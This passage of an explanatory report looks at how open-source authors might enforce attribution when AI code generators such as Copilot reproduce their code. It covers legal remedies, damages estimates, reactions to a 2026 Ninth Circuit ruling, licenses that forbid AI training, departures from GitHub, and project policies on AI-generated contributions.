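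GitHub's code referencing feature could provide better evidence. If GitHub records how often users open a link to the original project, an author could estimate how many visitors the project lost when Copilot returned the function without a link. The author would then need to show how many visitors usually become sponsors or customers. The estimated loss would probably be a few dollars for a single small function, but it could be substantial for a widely used library.

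### Orders to give credit

The original complaint asked for a permanent injunction requiring changes to Copilot so that its output would include the missing information. LWN notes that the complaint listed this request first, followed by attorney's fees and nine requests for damages. Because attribution is hard to price, many authors might value such an order more than money.

Before granting an injunction on the federal claims, a court would ask whether the author faces harm that money can't repair, and would weigh the hardships on both sides and the public interest. California law also requires that damages be inadequate before a court orders someone to perform a contract. The programmers argued in *Class Action Complaint* that copies without their licenses would spread until enforcement could no longer stop them. This argument is persuasive for code that Copilot returns often, but the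 early ruling in *Jacobsen* shows that a judge may still want evidence of harm.

An order covering all output would be hard to carry out because GitHub often can't identify the original author. A court could more realistically order GitHub to block a particular function or to show source links to every user by default.

The claims also support different orders. An injunction under Section 1202(b) can stop a company from deleting notices, but under the Ninth Circuit's reading it probably could not require the company to add notices to text that never had them. An infringement injunction would stop the copying. An order enforcing the license as a contract best suits an author who wants attribution, because the license requires the notice. The Software Freedom Conservancy is seeking a similar order requiring Vizio to provide source code. Even under a contract order, GitHub could comply by no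 longer returning the function, which would end the breach without giving the author credit.

### One library and 1,000 copies

Suppose the example function is part of one MIT-licensed library, and a generator returns it verbatim, without its notice, to 1,000 customers. Suppose also that the author wins every disputed point about liability.

Under the DMCA, an author could recover $2.5 million to $25 million for 1,000 violations, one per output. The complaint counts three violations per output, which would raise the range to between $7.5 million and $75 million. If the court instead finds one violation because a script deleted the header once before training, the range is $2,500 to $25,000.

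Under copyright law, the 1,000 copies involve one work. If the author registered the library in time, statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 for willful infringement. The author probably can't get more awards by suing the customers as well. In *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed only one award for a fabric design because one company was jointly liable with every other infringer in the case.

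If the author registered late, the profits are likely to be tiny. At Copilot's original price of $10 a month, 1,000 customers pay $10,000 in the month they receive the function. If each accepted 200 suggestions that month and all were equally valuable, the function's share of the revenue would be $50 before costs.

For breach of contract, the author has to prove a loss. If the author sells a license without the notice requirement for $100, and the court accepts that 20 of the code generator's customers would have bought one, the loss is $2,000. If the author has never sold anything, the award may be nominal.

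| Claim | Library registered in time | Library registered late or not at all | Chief obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1202(b) | $2.5 million to $25 million if each output is a violation; $2,500 to $25,000 if there was one removal | The same | Proving that someone removed the notice from an existing copy |
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $30,000; up to $150,000 if willful | Late: actual loss plus profits, here about $50 at most in profits. Not at all: no lawsuit over an American work | Fair use |
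| Breach of contract | Proven loss, here $2,000; otherwise nominal damages at best | The same | Proving that the company agreed to the license |

A lawsuit could easily cost more than all but the largest of these amounts. A court may order the loser to pay the winner's attorney's fees under the DMCA, and under copyright law if the author registered in time. Under either law, an author who loses may have to pay the defendant's fees. In a contract case each side normally pays its own lawyers, because the six licenses have no clause on attorney's fees.

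Authors can pursue infringement claims more cheaply before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office. It can award statutory damages of up to $15,000 for a work registered in time. It can also award up to $7,500 for a work registered late, for which a federal court can't award statutory damages. The Board does not hear claims under Section 1202(b) or for breach of contract. A defendant can also refuse to take part, and the author would then have to sue in federal court or give up the claim.

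## How developers and open-source organizations responded

Few open-source authors can afford a lawsuit over a missing notice. Programmers who object to code generators have mostly changed their licenses, moved to other hosting sites or written rules for their own projects. Almost all of this happened before the Ninth Circuit ruled in September 2026. Several organizations commented on the ruling, but no major project appears to have changed its license, host or rules because of it.

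### Reactions to the ruling

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses under it. Its new executive director, Duane O'Brien, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court answered "a narrow question about one provision of the DMCA" and did not decide whether the companies had honored the licenses. He said that nearly every open-source license is "unambiguous" about keeping notices, and that companies building AI tools should honor those terms like anyone else.

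That correctly describes what the licenses require of anyone who distributes a copy. They are less clear about whether a generated suggestion is a copy, and the two sides will dispute that in the district court.

Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy warned against overreading the decision and pointed out that the court left room for generated code to infringe copyright. The opinion supports her reading because, according to Vaughan-Nichols, the panel declined to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims", which assumes that some authors have an ordinary infringement claim. That possibility helps other authors more than the five programmers, who never brought such a claim.

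EFF, which had supported the defendants, published its response on the day of the ruling. Mullin called the decision a big win for "internet users and programmers", but programmers were on both sides of the case. Those who use code generators or write software that resembles existing programs face less legal risk, while the programmer who wrote the example function has lost a claim against a company that returns it without the notice.

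The trade group CCIA went further, claiming in the title of its article that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI Training". That is wrong, because the panel did not consider the claim about training data. CCIA also says that the court adopted its position, but the panel did not rule on the argument in CCIA's brief that this kind of training is fair use. Later in the article, CCIA says more carefully that the decision is "not a blanket defense" and that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability, and the open-source organizations agree.

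People had misread an earlier ruling in the case in much the same way. LWN's *Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims* (2024) passed on a news report that described the June 2024 dismissal as a setback for developers who argued that Copilot unlawfully trained on their work. The DMCA claim that Tigar dismissed concerned Copilot's output. One reader replied that the report's description was a bad summary of the opinion.

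The plaintiffs' lawyers, GitHub and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, do not appear to have issued statements about the September ruling. Miller's opinion lists the lawyers behind six amicus briefs in the appeal, none from an organization devoted mainly to open source. Publishers of books, news and journals argued for the programmers.

Some open-source advocates seem to have had doubts about the lawsuit from the start. When the programmers sued in November 2022, the Software Freedom Conservancy urged their lawyers to follow its principles for enforcing the GPL, which put compliance ahead of money. The lawyers estimated damages under the DMCA alone at more than $9 billion.

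### Whether authors are owed credit for learning or only for copying

In October 2022, a few weeks before the lawsuit, Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, posted that Copilot had produced large parts of his code for sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros). The output included neither his name nor the code's license, the LGPL, a less restrictive relative of the GPL. Davis had turned on the filter for blocking public code. Alex Graveley, an engineer who had led Copilot's development at GitHub, replied that the two pieces of code were similar but different.

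This is the dispute over version (b) of the example function. If the generated code came from Davis's file and kept his way of writing the routine, the license still applies despite small differences, even if that rule is hard to automate. Graveley was right about the practical difficulty, since no program can reliably tell which of two similar files derives from the other.

Almost nobody argues that a person may pass on version (a) without the notice. People disagree about version (c), the new code that a model can write partly because it learned from the author's file. O'Brien's statement that anyone who "builds on" open-source work should honor its terms could apply to either version.

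People who think a model can learn from code without crediting its author compare the model to a human reader. They argue that a programmer who studied the example function as a student doesn't owe its author a notice in every date parser they write afterward. Opponents reply that a company copies millions of files in full to train a model, and that the model can sometimes repeat forty lines exactly, which few human readers could do.

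Both replies are accurate, but neither shows that anyone owes credit for version (c). The complete copies are inside the company, where even the MIT License requires only that they keep the notice. The model's ability to repeat forty lines matters when it does repeat them, and that output is a copy. The six licenses in the lawsuit require attribution for copies, portions and derivative works, not for knowledge gained by reading.

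An author can still think this is unfair. The licenses date from a time when learning from code meant that one person read it and perhaps later reported a bug or contributed. A model is trained on all of GitHub at once, and its training brings the projects no bug reports or contributions.

Crediting every repository a model learned from would also be difficult in practice. OpenAI collected the Python files for the original Codex from 54 million repositories. A list with one line for each would fill more than a million pages at 50 lines a page. If every suggestion came with a copy of the list, users would learn nothing from it about the suggestion itself.

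A public, searchable list of training sources would be much more useful. BigCode, the open research project behind StarCoder, lets programmers check whether its training data contains their repositories and ask to have their code left out of later versions. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires developers to list their public training data and where to get it, but only if they want to call the system open source. The Software Freedom Conservancy asked GitHub in 2022 which repositories and licenses were in Copilot's training data, but GitHub does not appear to have published a list.

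Such a list would help an author who found version (b) by proving that the developer had the original file, but it would not put an author's name on any output.

In 2021 the Free Software Foundation called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust", mainly because it is proprietary software that runs on someone else's servers, and paid for a series of papers on the legal questions. In 2026, after learning that a book it had published under a free license was in a dataset at issue in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the foundation said that in a lawsuit of that kind it would ask for users' freedom as compensation, meaning the model, the training data and the source code. That demand follows from the purpose of copyleft, but an American court would be very unlikely to order it. Copyright law provides for damages, injunctions and the destruction of infringing copies, but doesn't give an owner the infringer's own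 work.

### Whether stronger copyright claims would help open source

EFF's objection to the lawsuit is about more than AI. In its July 2025 brief, EFF warned that the programmers' reading of Section 1202 would expose people to claims for leaving out a name even when their use was otherwise lawful, such as a fair use. EFF accepted that many of these defendants would eventually win because of other limits in the section, but it expected legal costs and unpredictable statutory damages to make many of them settle. It said that "copyright trolls", who sue mainly to collect settlements, already work this way.

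EFF overstated the law when it wrote that courts across the country had adopted the identicality requirement. Tigar had allowed the appeal because district courts disagreed about it.

Copyright trolls are a real danger to open source. Patrick McHardy, a former leading developer of the Linux kernel's firewall software, demanded money from many companies in Germany for violating the GPL. His project suspended him in 2016 over how he enforced the license. Under the programmers' theory, someone like McHardy could have threatened to sue an American company for at least $2,500 for every copy without a notice. Open-source projects could have been targets too, since they often reuse each other's code and sometimes lose a header when they copy it. Section 1202(b) requires knowledge, which should protect a project that made an honest mistake, but a volunteer who gets a lawyer's letter may not want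 to go to court to rely on that defense.

Free software also depends on the limits of copyright. The GNU project began in the 1980s by writing free replacements for the tools of Unix, a proprietary operating system. This was lawful because copyright did not cover what those tools did. A rule making authors liable for any similarity to existing code would have threatened that work. The programmers wanted their names to stay on copies and derivatives of their code, and did not ask for such a broad rule.

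boxofcables.dev's *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress* made a harsher case against the lawsuit. It warned that the plaintiffs seemed ready to bring patent claims over open-source software, a problem that the community had largely solved with version 3.0 of the GPL and agreements to share patents. None of the programmers' complaints contained a patent claim. The post also noted that Matthew Butterick, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, criticized Bill Gates's open letter to computer hobbyists even though the lawsuit rests on the same idea, that developers may set the terms for their own software. The irony is fair, but it is no argument against the plaintiffs, because every open-source license rests on that idea.

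Shortly before suing, Butterick published a website arguing that Copilot would starve open-source communities, because a programmer who gets a function from Copilot has no reason to visit the project it came from, report a bug or join in. According to The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear*, he continued to raise the possible license violations after the district court dismissed other claims.

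Some evidence suggests that projects are losing visitors. Adam Wathan, the creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular MIT-licensed toolkit for designing web pages, announced in January 2026 that his company had laid off three of its four engineers. He reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, although more people than ever were using Tailwind. The company had found customers for its paid products through the documentation, but programmers no longer needed to read it because AI tools wrote the code for them.

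Better attribution probably wouldn't have prevented this. A program built with Tailwind normally installs the toolkit as a package, with its name and license. Wathan lost readers because a model had learned how to use his work, and the MIT License doesn't require credit for that. Attribution matters more to the author of a small function that a generator copies into a program, because the notice may be the only sign that the project exists.

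Some programmers fear a deliberate attack on licenses more than an accidental omission. A website called Malus advertised that its AI "robots" would recreate any open-source project so that customers could escape attribution and copyleft. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open-source licenses, concluded in *Malus* that the site was a provocation rather than a serious business. She added that people have declared copyleft dead many times, and that permissive licenses require so little that nobody would bother to get around them. Her argument about permissive licenses holds for a company choosing between rewriting a library and copying a notice, but a code generator can drop the notice without anyone deciding to avoid it.

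### Licenses that forbid AI training

Some programmers have added license terms that forbid using their code to train AI. One collection on GitHub offers "Non-AI" versions of familiar licenses, including MIT and BSD. These versions keep the usual permissions but prohibit putting the code in a training dataset or using it to improve a machine-learning system.

Software under such a license isn't open source as OSI uses the term. Under the sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, a license may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. AI development is also such a field. The FSF's definition of free software excludes this software too, because it requires the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

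Adding a ban on training to a license creates practical problems for the author. The JSON License, a variant of the MIT License, requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil". Debian and Fedora, two large Linux distributions, treat it as non-free, and the Apache Software Foundation stopped its projects from adding code under it. A library with a ban on training would probably meet the same reaction, and its author would lose many users.

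Authors who use version 3.0 of the GPL have another problem, because the license lets recipients remove any "further restriction" that someone adds. In *Neo4j v. PureThink*, a dispute over a database company's license, a federal judge in California held that the same clause in the AGPL didn't let users remove a restriction that the copyright owner had added. The FSF disputes that reading. An author who relies on it would also end up with a modified GPL that other GPL projects can't safely combine with their own code.

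Some proposals would allow training under certain conditions instead of forbidding it. In 2025, Grant Shanklin and colleagues proposed a "contextual copyleft" license that would require developers who train a generative model on the licensed code to release the model openly. Such a condition is easier to reconcile with the Open Source Definition than a ban, since the GPL already requires people to share what they build. A license could similarly require developers to publish a list of their training sources.

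If training is fair use, an AI developer can ignore both the bans and the conditions without infringing American copyright. The author could still sue for breach of contract, but a clear ban might make it harder to prove that the developer agreed to the license, because a developer that trains on the code despite the ban is not accepting the author's offer.

A ban can have more effect in the European Union, where the exception for text and data mining doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right. A reservation for material published online has to be machine-readable, so a sentence in a LICENSE file may not be enough. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that a photo agency's reservation in ordinary language had not met that standard in 2021. A reservation is also hard to reconcile with keeping the MIT License, which allows people to deal in the software "without restriction".

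Changing a license does very little for an author whose function has already been used to train a model. The new terms cover only later versions. Anyone who received an earlier version under the MIT License, including a company that downloaded it years ago, may keep using it on those terms. The author also can't withdraw permission that other contributors gave. The old attribution terms still apply to the earlier version, so the author keeps whatever claim already existed over output that omits the notice.

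### Leaving GitHub

The Software Freedom Conservancy began a campaign called "Give Up GitHub" in June 2022, nine days after Copilot became a paid product. It stopped using GitHub for its own projects and said it would accept new member projects only if they planned to leave GitHub. ShiftMag's *Lawsuit against GitHub Copilot AI dismissed* describes Copilot as the tipping point for the campaign. The Conservancy also objected that GitHub is proprietary software. It asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the source code of Windows and Office if training on any code was fair use.

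That is a good question about fairness, but it is weaker as a legal argument. Even if Microsoft believed that copyright allowed training on Windows, it might keep that code out of the training data to protect trade secrets, which public code does not contain.

Other projects left GitHub later, for mixed reasons. The developers of Zig, a programming language, announced in November 2025 that they were moving to Codeberg, a code-hosting site run by a Berlin nonprofit. They complained mainly about faults in GitHub's automated testing system, and also about how GitHub promoted Copilot to people filing bug reports. Gentoo, a Linux distribution that runs its own servers, had used GitHub to mirror its repositories and accept outside contributions. It began accepting contributions on Codeberg in February 2026 and said it was moving mostly because GitHub kept trying to force Copilot on its repositories.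 Neither project said that a generator had reproduced its code without credit, so these departures are poor evidence of how much developers care about attribution.

One legal advantage of moving to Codeberg is that code that exists only there never falls under GitHub's terms of service. GitHub couldn't cite those terms to defend training on the code and would have to rely on the open-source license or fair use.

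Keeping the code off GitHub altogether is much harder. Open-source licenses let anyone upload a copy, and popular projects have many forks, which are copies that other users keep in their own accounts. Under GitHub's terms, closing an account doesn't delete content that others have forked. To forbid uploads to GitHub, an author would have to give up the open-source license.

Other companies can collect code wherever it is public. BigCode built the second version of its training dataset from Software Heritage, an archive that gathers source code from many hosting sites. Codeberg has tried to slow automated collection by making each visitor's browser solve a small computing task, but in August 2025 it reported that some AI crawlers had started solving these tasks.

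The move comes too late for the example function, because deleting the repository doesn't remove the code from a company's training files or from a finished model. Deletion may also harm the author, because GitHub's code referencing feature can link a matching suggestion only to files in its index. If the original disappears and a stranger's copy remains, the link may credit the stranger. An author who wants to leave should therefore keep a dated record of the repository and its history.

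### Project rules on AI-generated contributions

Projects also have to decide what to do when someone submits code from a generator. A contributor could unknowingly submit the example function without its notice, and the project would then distribute it that way.

Many projects rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the Linux kernel project introduced in 2004. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they wrote the code and have the right to submit it, or that it comes from earlier work under a suitable license. A contributor who accepted forty lines from Copilot may not know whether either statement is true.

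| Project | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | April 2024: forbids contributions made with the help of AI language tools | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| NetBSD, an operating system | May 2024: presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted"; the core team must approve it in writing | Uncertain licensing |
| QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware | June 2025: declines contributions believed to include or derive from AI-generated content | Contributors can't credibly certify its origin |
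| Linux kernel | Early 2026: allows AI assistance, but a person must review the code, sign off on it and name the tool | Human responsibility and openness |

QEMU's rule is the most closely connected to attribution. Its developers reasoned that a contributor can't honestly sign the certificate for generated code because the law on such code is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does little to change this. Under the ruling, a generator probably didn't "remove" a notice, but a contributor still doesn't know whether the code copies someone's work under a license that requires a notice.

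The kernel's developers accept the same risk but hold the human contributor responsible for it. They forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can certify the code's origin. They ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name and version of the model. That line credits the tool but not the programmer whose function it may have reproduced. If authors later find that a model reproduces their code, however, they can search the project's history for contributions made with that model.

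The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the kernel and many other projects, comes closer to protecting the original author. In its general guidance, it tells contributors to check whether AI output includes someone else's copyrighted material. If it does, they should confirm that they have permission to use it and supply the notice, attribution and license terms with the contribution. The MIT License requires them to pass on this information. But contributors can follow the guidance only if they recognize the material, so the guidance works best with a tool that reports matches to existing code.

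These rules are all hard to enforce because a maintainer usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a short function. They also apply only to what a project accepts directly. Gentoo's ban doesn't cover the software Gentoo packages, so it still distributes Linux kernels that contain AI-assisted code.

Projects may also be unable to use copyright to enforce attribution terms on some generated code. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, explains that in most countries only a natural person can be an author, with Britain and Ireland as exceptions. If a model wrote a function with too little human involvement, nobody may own it. This could apply to version (c) but not to version (a), because the forty lines still belong to the person who wrote them, however a contributor or a tool labels their origin.

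Contribution rules help if the function turns up in an open project. Its author can see the code, find the change that introduced it and ask the maintainers to restore the two comment lines. Maintainers who require contributors to certify their code have little reason to refuse. The rules can't remove the function from a model or make a company credit its author. If the function ends up in a closed commercial product, the author may never find out.
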